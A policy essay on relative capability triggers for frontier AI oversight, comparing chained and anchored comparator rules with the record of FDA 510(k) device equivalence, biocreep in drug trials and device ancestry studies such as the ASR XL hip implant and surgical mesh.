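# Relative capability triggers for frontier AI oversight and the record of medical device equivalence

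## What is a relative trigger, and why look to medical devices?

Developers release new versions of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, every few months, and someone has to decide how closely to examine each one. A relative trigger is a rule that requires more scrutiny when a new model differs from an already assessed model, called the comparator, by more than a set margin. Suppose a developer gives the same biology test to a new model and to one it assessed last year, with a margin of five points. If the new model scores eight points higher, the developer must do a full assessment, meaning a complete evaluation of the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards. If it scores three points higher, a quick comparison by automated tests is enough.

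An absolute threshold is a fixed level of capability, computing power or risk that triggers duties regardless of what earlier models could do. Legislators have mostly used absolute thresholds in their AI rules. US medical device law has relied on comparison since 1976, so researchers have had time to study the results.

### Absolute thresholds in AI law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). Such a model is classed as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The European Commission can also decide to place a model trained with less computing power in that class.

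California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning later applied to an earlier model, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by counting each update separately. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. SB 53 has a relative element too. A "substantially modified" version of an existing model needs a new transparency report, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. The existing version is therefore the comparator, and the developer sets the margin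 of change that requires a new report.

In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump instructed federal agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination. A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot tell what the level is or whether officials will change it as models improve. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, advised developers to start assessing their models'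 cyber capabilities themselves.

### Two uses of comparison

A regulator or developer can use comparison to start a full assessment when a model is ahead of its comparator, or to excuse the model from duties when it is not. Both uses appear in *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on testing practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. According to the Forum, some developers may set in advance a jump in performance or a period of time that triggers a more comprehensive assessment, however far the model seems to be from a dangerous level. A developer can also treat a new model as acceptable because it is broadly weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or because it is about as capable as one that particular safeguards have made safe and gets similar safeguards itself.

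The two uses can rest on the same test scores and still lead to different results when the scores are unclear. An alarm sounds only when there is evidence of a difference, so a model can pass because the test was noisy or insensitive. An excuse requires evidence of similarity, so a strict regulator can leave the duties in place when the test is noisy. But once the regulator accepts the excuse, the comparison replaces the evidence from a full assessment, and a mistake in it may go unnoticed until the model causes harm. Much therefore depends on who has to prove what, and setting a numerical margin does not decide that.

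### Four possible comparators

The choice of comparator matters at least as much as the margin. A new model could be compared with the previous release, the last fully assessed model, a fixed original model or the best model on the market. Suppose a rule sets a margin of five points, and an original model that had a full assessment scored 40 points on some test. Each of the next six releases scores four points higher than the one before.

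| Comparator | Releases that set off a full assessment | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release | None | Chained |
| Last fully assessed model | Second, fourth and sixth | Anchored |
| Fixed original model | Second to sixth | Anchored |
| Best model on the market | None, if a rival scores 64 or more throughout | Depends on how the rival's model was accepted |

If each release is compared with the previous one, the sixth scores 64, 24 points above the only fully examined model, without any release ever breaking the rule. This is called chained comparison, because each new model is compared with one that was itself accepted only by comparison. Anchored comparison allows only comparators that have been fully assessed. In the example, measuring from the last fully assessed model keeps the unexamined gap within five points but requires three full assessments.

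A fixed original model also gives an anchor, but progress soon carries every release past the margin, after which the rule works like an absolute threshold. California legislators tried something similar in the May 2024 version of SB 1047, a bill that the governor later vetoed. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that this version covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. The clause would have covered capable models that needed little computing power. After industry objections, legislators dropped it and narrowed the bill by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

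Comparing a new model with the best one on the market makes a company's duties depend on what its rivals have released. For the market leader, the best model on sale may be its own previous release, in which case each release is again compared with the one before it. Other rules direct scrutiny to every model near the top of the market. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, counts a model or system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of general tests is at most a year behind the state of the art. It also warns that some systems, such as those trained on particular kinds of data, might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general tests. A rule based only on overall rank would miss these systems.

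### Why regulators and developers want comparison

The plainest reason to compare models is that it takes less time and effort than a "bottleneck" assessment. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can compare two models within days because the work consists mostly of automated benchmarks. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that people now lack and would need to cause severe harm, such as the laboratory skill a novice would need to make a biological weapon, and testers then check whether the model can supply it. For a model near a level of concern, this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the early findings are worrying. The most realistic method is threat simulation, in which some novices might work through a safe imitation of an attack's steps with the model and others without it, while testers measure how much the model raises the success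 rate. The Forum calls these studies "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that they are feasible for every model. It suggests running them periodically and carrying the findings over to representative models, which is itself a form of comparison.

These estimates come from an association of developers, who gain from lighter testing. They also describe methods in use around early 2025, and the Forum expected automation to shorten the work. Their ranking is still easy to believe, since trials with human participants will continue to take longer than benchmarks for some time.

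Public authorities are short of people as well as time. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to demand documents and model access from frontier developers, to run evaluations, and to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that 36 people would use these powers. A team that size cannot examine every release in depth. By about mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the EU's threshold, including five from Anthropic and seven language models from OpenAI. The group left out variants built on the same base model, so a regulator who looked at each release separately would have had more than 33 to examine.

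Fixed thresholds also become outdated, in two ways. One is that as training runs grow, a threshold that once covered only a handful of exceptional models comes to cover ordinary ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects future training compute and how developers will divide it among large and small models. It estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts date from spring 2025 and extrapolate from the same Epoch database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their ranges are also wide, with Epoch's 2027 projections running from about 10 models in its cautious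 scenario to 80 in its aggressive one, but even the low figures imply a growing number of models to oversee.

Better algorithms let developers build capable models with less computing power, so some capable models will fall below a threshold based on computing power. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* attributes this weakness to using computing power as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Lawmakers accept the weakness because a developer can estimate computing power before training begins and so knows early which duties will apply. A relative trigger lacks this advantage because test scores can't be compared until there is a model to test.

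Lawmakers knew that their numbers would become outdated. The AI Act's recitals, published by the AI Act Service Desk, describe the compute figure as an "initial threshold" to be adjusted later. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. In California, the Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

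A threshold tied to the frontier would adjust automatically as the frontier moved. Kumar and Manning also counted the models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, and their median forecast stayed at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around such a number. But a model covered in 2025 would escape the rule in 2028 if the frontier had moved far enough, even though the model would be no less dangerous. Comparing models therefore reveals little about safety unless someone also tracks the distance to a dangerous level. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that a modest gain over an assessed model may be tolerable far from a level of concern, but that close to one, a small gain on a benchmark could mean real progress towards it.

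### The medical device precedent

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has compared new medical devices with existing ones on a large scale for half a century. It requires premarket approval (PMA) for high-risk devices, which means the manufacturer must present direct evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Most of the devices it reviews go through 510(k) clearance instead. The manufacturer cites a legally marketed device, the predicate, and the FDA clears the new one if it finds "substantial equivalence", the legal finding that the new device is as safe and effective as its predicate. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* explains that clearance generally requires no clinical trial, while PMA review often takes longer than the 180 days that FDA protocols allow. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* notes that the predicate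 may itself have come through 510(k). In the vocabulary of AI triggers, device clearance therefore uses comparison as an excuse and permits chains.

In a recall, a manufacturer removes or corrects a device on the market that breaks the FDA's rules, for instance because it is defective or endangers health. Manufacturers usually do this voluntarily. Class I recalls, the most serious category, are for products likely to cause serious harm or death. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* covers the 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) from 2008 to 2017. By the end of 2019, 3,012 of them had been recalled, including 216 in Class I recalls. The 310 devices that came through premarket approval in the same decade had a higher recall rate, 27.1% against 10.7%, but that route is for riskier products, so the difference is poor evidence of which kind of review works better.

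The device system has run for five decades, and no AI developer or regulator has a record that long. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* counts 48,376 devices cleared by the FDA between 2008 and 2023. Because manufacturers name their predicates, researchers can reconstruct a device's ancestry and check it against later recalls. They can also look for two faults that any system of comparison might share. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how a flaw in a predicate can persist in its successor, since equivalence supports only the conclusion that the new device adds no new hazard and works at least as well as its predicate. The other fault is predicate creep, in which small accepted differences build up along a chain until the newest device is unlike the first.

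The parallel is limited because a hip implant has one purpose and its maker can describe its parts, whereas a frontier model has many uses and may have abilities its developer has not yet discovered. Still, reviewers in both fields face a similar decision about how far to trust an earlier examination of a different product. The device record can therefore help show whether relative triggers can work for frontier AI and, if so, which comparator and margin to use and how often to repeat the full assessment.

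## How does the FDA decide that a new device is equivalent to an old one?

Until 1976 most medical devices reached American patients without any FDA review, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), an independent study that the FDA requested. A 1938 law banned adulterated and misbranded devices, but it gave the agency no control over the introduction of new ones, according to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that went on sale in 1970, led to many unintended pregnancies, serious infections and a few deaths. Pacemakers, heart valves and defibrillators also caused concern. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments, enacted on 28 May 1976.

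### Three risk classes and the first predicates

Under the Amendments, the FDA puts each type of device in one of three classes, depending on how much control it needs. For Class I devices, such as the nasal tubes that deliver oxygen, general rules on manufacturing, labelling and reporting are enough. Class II devices, such as dialysis machines, also need "special controls", for instance testing guidelines or patient registries. Class III is for devices that sustain life, matter greatly to health or may carry an unreasonable risk, if the lighter controls cannot give reasonable assurance of safety. Replacement heart valves are in Class III, and their makers need premarket approval.

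A new device is in Class III by default. If the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to a predicate, the device joins the predicate's class and must meet the same requirements.

Congress let devices already on sale in 1976 stay on the market because it could not remove them all while the FDA reviewed them. If every new device had then needed premarket approval, the makers of the old devices would have had the market to themselves, so Congress also let in any new device that was substantially equivalent to an existing one. In 1982 the FDA's commissioner told a House subcommittee that this allowed firms to sell "me-too versions of pre-1976 devices". The first predicates, the older devices used for comparison, qualified because they were on sale by 1976, and the FDA had generally not assessed them. An AI law built the same way would accept every model released before the law took effect as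 a comparator, whether or not anyone had examined it.

Congress meant the equivalence process as a "short-term expedient", according to the Institute of Medicine. It lasted because much of the rest of the plan failed. The Washington lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro recounts in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014) that the FDA took 14 years to classify the existing device types and issued very few of the performance standards that were supposed to govern Class II. Premarket approval was also slow, averaging 1,200 hours per review against 20 for a 510(k) submission, according to testimony to Congress in 1987. Even among high-risk (Class III) devices, nearly 1,000 of the roughly 1,100 introduced since 1976 had entered the market as equivalents of older ones, according to a 1983 House report.

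In 1990 Congress wrote the FDA's working definition of equivalence into law. It also dropped the requirement that a manufacturer citing a recent predicate show a chain of clearances leading back to a device from before 1976. The change freed manufacturers from comparison with 1976 technology, but it also meant that reviewers no longer had to look at where a chain began. The FDA had still not settled the final class of some old Class III types, and it kept clearing new versions of them by equivalence in the meantime. In 2014 about two dozen types were still in this position, including one kind of metal-on-metal hip joint.

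The stopgap has become the usual route through premarket review. The FDA issued 2,895 clearances and 44 premarket approvals in the 2013 fiscal year, or 98.5% against 1.5%, according to agency figures cited by Shapiro. The recall research described earlier gives almost the same split for 2008 to 2017. These shares leave out devices exempt from premarket review. In 2011, the Institute of Medicine reported that exempt devices made up about two-thirds of those entering the market each year.

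### One knee implant, step by step

FDA reviewers decide on equivalence by following a flowchart in *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the agency's guidance for staff and manufacturers. One of its examples is a new artificial knee with coating X. Knee implants with coatings A, B and C are already on sale, and so is a hip implant with coating X.

Reviewers first check that the manufacturer has cited a valid predicate. It can be a device sold before 28 May 1976 that does not need premarket approval, one that the FDA has moved down from Class III, or one that the FDA has already found equivalent to another device. The maker of the new knee cites the implant with coating A, which qualifies. The manufacturer chooses the predicate, which can be of any age. However, a device that needs premarket approval cannot be a predicate, which excludes the products that the FDA has examined most closely. The law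 also excludes devices that the FDA has taken off the market and those that a court has found adulterated or misbranded. A voluntary recall by the manufacturer does not disqualify a device.

The new device must then have the same intended use as the predicate, meaning the same general purpose. Its "indications for use", the diseases and patients it is for, may differ somewhat. Both implants replace a knee joint, so the new one passes. It might not have passed if its maker had cited an uncoated knee implant, because a coated one attaches to the bone differently and the FDA would probably have treated that as a new use. The outcome can depend on which predicate the manufacturer picks.

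Equivalence can also depend on how broadly the FDA defines a use. Cytori Therapeutics sought clearance for devices that extracted stem cells from fat, citing predicates that collected cells from blood and bone marrow. It argued that all of them prepared cells from tissue. The FDA held that the type of tissue was part of the use and refused clearance, and a federal appeals court accepted that as reasonable in 2013. Shapiro takes the case as evidence that reviewers can tell predicates apart when they want to. But rejections on this ground accounted for only about a tenth of the FDA's findings of non-equivalence.

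Next, reviewers compare technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source. If these are the same, the device is equivalent and the flowchart ends there. But the FDA rarely sees a device identical to its predicate. Coating X has a different chemical profile from coating A, so the review of the knee continues.

Reviewers must now decide whether the difference raises "different questions of safety and effectiveness". The FDA defines such a question as one that did not apply to the predicate but poses a significant concern for the new device. For a new coating, reviewers ask whether the body tolerates it and whether it affects how firmly the implant holds. Both questions also applied to coating A, so the knee passes. A laser for dissecting embryos would fail if the predicate were a mechanical tool for the same job, because the laser's heat might harm the embryo and reviewers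 of the mechanical tool did not have to consider heat.

This step most resembles the margin in a relative trigger, but the FDA sets no number for it. A device can perform very differently from its predicate and stay within the margin, provided that the same kinds of test can show whether the difference matters. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) states that even a device with AI can be equivalent to one without it if the two have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions. The FDA rarely rejects a device at this step. The weakness of such a margin is that reviewers have to recognise a new hazard before they can ask about it.

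In the last step, reviewers assess the evidence, starting with whether the proposed test methods are sound. The knee's maker can cite the hip implant with coating X and argue that the methods used to measure that coating's strength, wear and compatibility with the body also suit a knee. The hip serves only as a "reference device", which supports the choice of methods but cannot replace the predicate. Reviewers then examine the results and clear the knee if the data show that it is as safe and effective as a legally marketed device.

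FDA reviewers ask for more data the further a new device departs from its predicate. They start with descriptions and bench tests, move to animal studies if questions remain, and ask for clinical data only when the other evidence is not enough. In 2014 the FDA's main device review office requested clinical data for fewer than 10% of submissions. By law, reviewers may ask only for the minimum information needed to decide on equivalence. For everything that has not changed, the agency relies partly on its earlier finding that the predicate was reasonably safe and effective.

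If the FDA refuses to find a device equivalent because the data are inadequate, the manufacturer can submit again with better data. If it refuses because the device has a new intended use or raises different questions of safety and effectiveness, the device stays in Class III, and more data in another 510(k) submission will not help.

### Several predicates, or none

A manufacturer may cite more than one predicate. The FDA gives the example of a dialysis catheter whose outer part resembles one earlier catheter and whose tip resembles another. A bedside monitor can also combine several measurements if each measurement has a predicate and the measurements do not interfere with one another. The agency prefers a single predicate and asks manufacturers who cite several to name a primary one. Multiple citations are still common. Shapiro sampled 200 clearances from 2013 and 2014 and counted 393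 predicates, an average of nearly two per device.

The FDA does not accept a "split predicate", where a manufacturer takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another device with a different use. Without that rule, a company could cite a precedent for each half of its claim even if nobody had ever examined the technology for that use. The rule does allow new combinations of features, as with the catheter, and reviewers must then judge whether the parts affect each other. That is manageable for a tube and its tip, but it would be much harder for an AI model that combined one predecessor's knowledge of biology with another's ability to act on its own.

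If no suitable predicate exists, the manufacturer has two main options. For a high-risk device, it applies for premarket approval. For a device of low or moderate risk, it can make a De Novo request, in which the FDA weighs the device's probable benefits and risks directly and decides which controls it needs. Until 2012, a manufacturer could make this request only after trying and failing to show equivalence.

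A device that comes through De Novo can serve as a predicate for later ones. It is the closest the system has to an anchored comparator, because the FDA has examined that device on its own evidence. According to Shapiro, by May 2014 the agency had used De Novo to create only 47 of the more than 1,800 device types in its regulations. A device cleared against a De Novo device also becomes a valid predicate, so the next device can be compared with one that was itself cleared by comparison.

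### Changes to a device already on sale

Manufacturers keep altering their devices after clearance, and a separate rule governs when an altered device needs a new submission. Under the rule, which appears in the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), a manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in intended use. The FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently.

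The manufacturer applies the rule first. If it makes a change to improve safety or effectiveness significantly, for example after reports of injuries, it will probably need a new clearance. For other changes it assesses the risks, which should include side effects of the change. A new sterilisation method, for instance, might weaken a material. The law firm Sidley (2017) told its clients that a submission is likely to be necessary when the assessment finds new risks or significant changes in existing ones.

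When the manufacturer concludes that a change needs no submission, it approves and records the change under its own quality system and keeps selling the device. FDA investigators can ask to see the records, but the agency does not review the change beforehand. The FDA (2017) defended this flexibility in a webinar, arguing that a rigid list of reportable changes would slow innovation and that the agency should step in only when necessary. This is reasonable, since few people would want a federal review of every minor change. But a series of changes that the agency has never seen can make a device somewhat different from the version it cleared, and how different depends largely on the manufacturer's own judgement. California's SB 53 leaves AI developers a similar judgement about their own updates.

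### Does equivalence show that a device is safe?

In October 1982, Medtronic told the FDA that it intended to sell the Model 4011 pacemaker lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. On 30 November, the agency found the lead equivalent to devices from before 1976, but warned that this was not an official approval. Lora Lohr received one in 1987. Her pacemaker failed three years later, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. When she and her husband sued, Medtronic argued that federal regulation of the device barred their state-law claims.

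The US Supreme Court let the Lohrs' claims go ahead. It quoted the lower court in saying that the 510(k) process "is focused on equivalence, not safety", and noted that nobody had formally reviewed the lead's design for safety or efficacy under the 1976 law. The FDA had compared the lead with an older device, so if the older device was dangerous, the newer one might be too.

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine made the same criticism of the whole process. It found that an assessment of equivalence "generally does not require evidence of safety or effectiveness". Medical Xpress' *FDA should invest in developing a new medical device clearance process* (2011) reported that the Institute's committee had concluded that the process lacked the legal basis to screen Class II devices reliably and could not be made to do so. The committee objected that clearance could not establish that a device was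 safe, but it did not claim that cleared devices were generally dangerous, and it saw no public health crisis. It wanted a new framework, with better monitoring of devices after sale.

Shapiro replies that both bodies described a process that no longer existed. The Model 4011 dates from 1982, before Congress had defined equivalence. Since 1990 the law has required a device with different technology to be as safe and effective as one already on the market, and to raise no different questions. Some submissions now run to thousands of pages, and Shapiro calls the 20-hour review a myth. The example of the coated knee partly supports him, because the knee's maker has to test the new coating. But the standard is still relative, so a knee that is only as good as a poor predicate meets it.

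Shapiro argues more broadly that comparison is a sound method for devices of moderate risk because it directs testing to what has changed. This works because engineers can usually test the elements of a device's safety, such as sterility, electrical safety and mechanical strength, separately. Most of these device types have also been in use for decades, and manufacturers must report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, so reviewers can require the next applicant to address problems that appeared in earlier devices. Shapiro compares the system to the common law, in which judges build on earlier decisions and gradually adapt them.

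How far this answers the critics depends on whether the known record belongs to a specific device or only to its general type. Shapiro himself notes that when the FDA classified the original device types, its advisory panels generally reviewed each type as a whole, without studying specific devices in detail. Decades of experience with artificial knees show that knees in general are worth implanting, but they are weaker evidence about one manufacturer's design, particularly if its predicate is recent. In Shapiro's sample the median predicate was less than four and a half years old, which he takes as a sign that the system keeps up with technology. It also means that many predicates had been on the market too briefly for slow failures to appear.

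If a whole type of device proves riskier than expected, the FDA can move it to Class III and demand premarket approval, but this correction can also come late. The FDA proposed this change in 2014 for surgical mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse, after surgeons had already been implanting cleared mesh in patients. Individual clearances are harder to undo, since the FDA cannot simply disregard them. Shapiro values this stability because manufacturers can plan around settled decisions, but it also keeps mistaken clearances in place. The agency reports rescinding only about 100 clearances in the programme's history.

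Outsiders have trouble checking the precedents. Shapiro complains that manufacturers write the public summaries of their own clearances and tend to keep them "deliberately vague", and that the FDA's larger review office does not publish its reasoning. He wants the agency to release its reviewers' memos, much as courts publish their judgments.

The defence therefore depends on parts that engineers can test separately and on a long record of use. Frontier AI models don't meet either condition very well, because a new training run can change many abilities at once and developers replace models within months. Shapiro also limits his case to Classes I and II. He accepts that the riskiest devices may justify the heavier burden of premarket approval, and he regards the FDA's past clearance of Class III devices by comparison as a transitional problem. By the same reasoning, any AI model close to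 a dangerous level would need a full assessment.

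## How do small permitted differences add up along a chain of approvals?

In the earlier example of six releases, chained comparison limited the increase at each step but not the total increase. When the margin is a factor instead of a number of points, the gap compounds. If each model may exceed its comparator by a factor of m, the newest may exceed the first by a factor of m^n after n steps. After ten steps, a margin of 1.1 allows a factor of 2.6, and a margin of 2 allows 1,024.

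Expressing differences as multiples suits a scale such as effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubles both the training computation and the efficiency of its algorithms, the new model has four times the effective compute of the old one.

### Seven releases under one rule

Suppose a developer fully assesses an original model and then releases seven more, each with 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The rule requires a full assessment when a model has at least 4 times the effective compute of its comparator.

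| Release | Multiple of the previous release | Multiple of the last fully assessed model | Multiple of the fixed original |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Third | 1.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 5.1 (trigger) | 5.1 (trigger) |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.6 (trigger) |
| Sixth | 1.5 | 2.3 | 11.4 (trigger) |
| Seventh | 1.5 | 3.4 | 17.1 (trigger) |

If the developer compares each release with the previous one, no release triggers a full assessment, even though the seventh has 17 times the effective compute of the original. If it compares each release with the last fully assessed model, the fourth triggers a full assessment because it has 5.1 times the original's effective compute, and later releases are then compared with the fourth. If it always compares releases with the original, the fourth and every later release trigger a full assessment.

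This developer stays well below the 4-times limit. Another could reach just under 4 times the previous level at each release and, after seven steps, almost 16,384 times the original level without a full assessment.

Chained comparison also favours small steps. A developer that made the same 17-fold advance in two equal releases would trigger an assessment each time, because each release would be 4.1 times the one before. Three equal releases would trigger no assessments, because each would be only 2.6 times the one before. This could happen without any intent to avoid scrutiny, since companies have commercial reasons to release often. Under an anchored rule, the number of full assessments depends mainly on how far the models advance. If each release were only 1.2 times the one before, the anchored rule would first trigger an assessment at the eighth release instead of the fourth.

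### Noisy measurements and a free choice of comparator

The example so far assumes that developers measure each multiple exactly. Suppose instead that measurements are typically off by about a quarter (a standard deviation of 0.25 on a logarithmic scale). The fourth release, whose true multiple is 5.1, would then measure below 4 about one time in six, and the developer would skip an assessment it should do. With an anchored comparator, this mistake usually lasts only one release, because the developer compares the fifth release with the same original, and that release's true multiple of 7.6 would measure below 4 only about one time in 200.

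When each model is compared only with the one before it, an underestimate is never corrected. A model that is really 5 times its predecessor but measures just below 4 becomes the comparator for the next release, and nobody measures that jump again.

The problem is worse if the developer can choose the comparator, even when every candidate is reasonable. Suppose ten earlier models are equally capable and each has a single test score with some random error. A new model looks least advanced next to the highest scorer, whose score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation is three points, the developer gains an average of 4.6 points, which nearly doubles a five-point margin. With only two candidates, the average gain is 1.7 points.

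A developer can gain this way without meaning to, since an honest search for the closest match to a stronger new model would tend to end at the same comparator. Testing the chosen comparator again would remove the gain, because the luck in its first score would not carry over to the second. A medical device manufacturer gains instead from a predicate that happened to perform poorly in tests, since the new device only has to be as good.

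### Biocreep in drug trials

Statisticians have studied the same problem in drug research, where they call it biocreep. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers try to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, describe how each new drug in a series of such trials could be slightly less effective than the last and still pass, until doctors are using one that does nothing or does harm.

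The usual non-inferiority margins allow small losses to add up. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, regulators typically want a new drug to preserve at least half of its comparator's effect. They also consider the smallest loss that would matter to patients, and apply whichever margin is narrower. If only the first rule applied and each drug kept exactly half of its predecessor's effect, the third successor would have an eighth of the original drug's effect.

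In practice the chain is less likely to reach that point. Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of trials, varying the effects of the new drugs, the choice of comparator and how researchers allowed for uncertainty about the comparator's effect. Biocreep was rare, except when the comparator's effect changed from one trial to the next. One likely reason is that researchers have to show with high confidence that the loss is smaller than the margin, so a drug that is worse by the full margin should pass only 2.5% of the time.

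That protection depends on careful trials. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the two groups more alike, and similarity counts as success in a non-inferiority trial. The drug that passes may then become the comparator for the next trial.

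The simulation is only partly reassuring for AI. Some of the steps in a series of drugs cancel out because a new drug can turn out better or worse than the last one, but AI developers intend every model to be more capable than its predecessor, so nearly all the steps go the same way. A regulator also cannot assume that the comparator stays constant, because an old assessment may no longer describe what a model can do with newer tools.

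Drug trial researchers recommend something close to anchored comparison. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, advises setting margins at least partly from trials that tested the comparator against a placebo. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* says that showing two experimental therapies are equivalent usually adds little to knowledge if neither has good evidence behind it. Many chains of device clearances began with a product that lacked such evidence and happened to be on sale before 1976.

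### From a drug test to a cancer test

Researchers trace a device's ancestry by finding the predicates listed in its clearance summary, then doing the same for each predicate. The resulting trees mostly show changes in what a device is for and how it works. They cannot show drift as a percentage, because the FDA has no numerical margin for equivalence.

Small permitted differences can add up quickly. *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) describes a test for finding where in the body a tumour began, which the FDA cleared in 2008. The test compares gene activity in the tumour with patterns from 15 common cancers. Its predicate was software from 2005 that helped diagnose autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a 1995 kit for detecting illegal drugs. All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database. The FDA accepted this broad similarity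 each time, so it took only two comparisons to get from a drug test to a cancer test.

### The 95 ancestors of a hip implant

The best-known chain of approvals led to the ASR XL, a DePuy hip implant in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) used the agency's database and freedom of information requests to trace the chain. They found 95 devices going back more than five decades, including 52 versions of the socket component and 15 femoral heads and sleeves.

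In September 2008, two months after the US clearance, Australia's joint replacement registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery among patients with the implant. In 2010, the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and recalled it worldwide in 2010. Both registries found the problem by following patients, and comparing the implant with earlier devices could not have replaced that.

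It is less clear that the long chain caused the ASR XL hip implant to fail. Ardaugh and colleagues chose an implant that had already failed, and successful hip implants may have equally long chains. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, which discusses their work, suggests a more specific cause. The ASR XL combined three characteristics that earlier devices had separately, and its maker did not have to test the combination in patients before selling it. The implants shed particles after they went on sale.

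On that account, the trouble came more from a new combination of parts than from gradual drift. A rule limiting how far the implant could differ from any one ancestor might have missed it, because each part closely matched one in an earlier device. A rigorous full assessment before sale would have had a better chance of catching it. Redberg, a cardiologist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), warned in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) that even premarket approval does not always involve randomised trials.

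### Surgical mesh

Researchers can avoid starting from a known failure by tracing every device of one type that the FDA cleared in a given period. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, did this for the 77 meshes cleared from 2013 to 2015. Surgeons implant these meshes to support damaged tissue, for example in hernia repair. Zargar and Carr built a network of meshes linked by claims of equivalence, then followed the links back as far as the public records allowed.

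Of the 77 meshes, 74 had a named predicate. The typical mesh cited only one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165. Only one of the new meshes directly cited a device from before 1976, but Zargar and Carr traced 52 of the 74 back to such a device, some in just two generations. The ancestry of the other 22 ended at a device with no recorded predicate. Six old meshes were at the far end of the network, and one of them, Mersilene, had 183 descendants.

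A network like this depends heavily on the evidence for a few early devices, and that evidence is thin. Zargar and Carr looked up the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976 and had no safety data on the FDA's website. Six had no public summary. The other three had summaries that mentioned bench tests but gave few details and no clinical data. The FDA may have more data than it publishes, so a gap in the public record does not prove that nobody ran the tests, but surgeons and outside researchers have no way to check.

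The same network shows how a flaw could spread. Manufacturers had recalled three of the ancestral meshes because faults in design or materials had caused serious and lasting injuries. These three had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls and had 24, 13 and 10 descendants. Twelve of the 74 recent meshes descended from at least one of the three, on average about three generations back, and five descended from all three. The recalls came before 2013, so the FDA could have known about them when it cleared the newer meshes.

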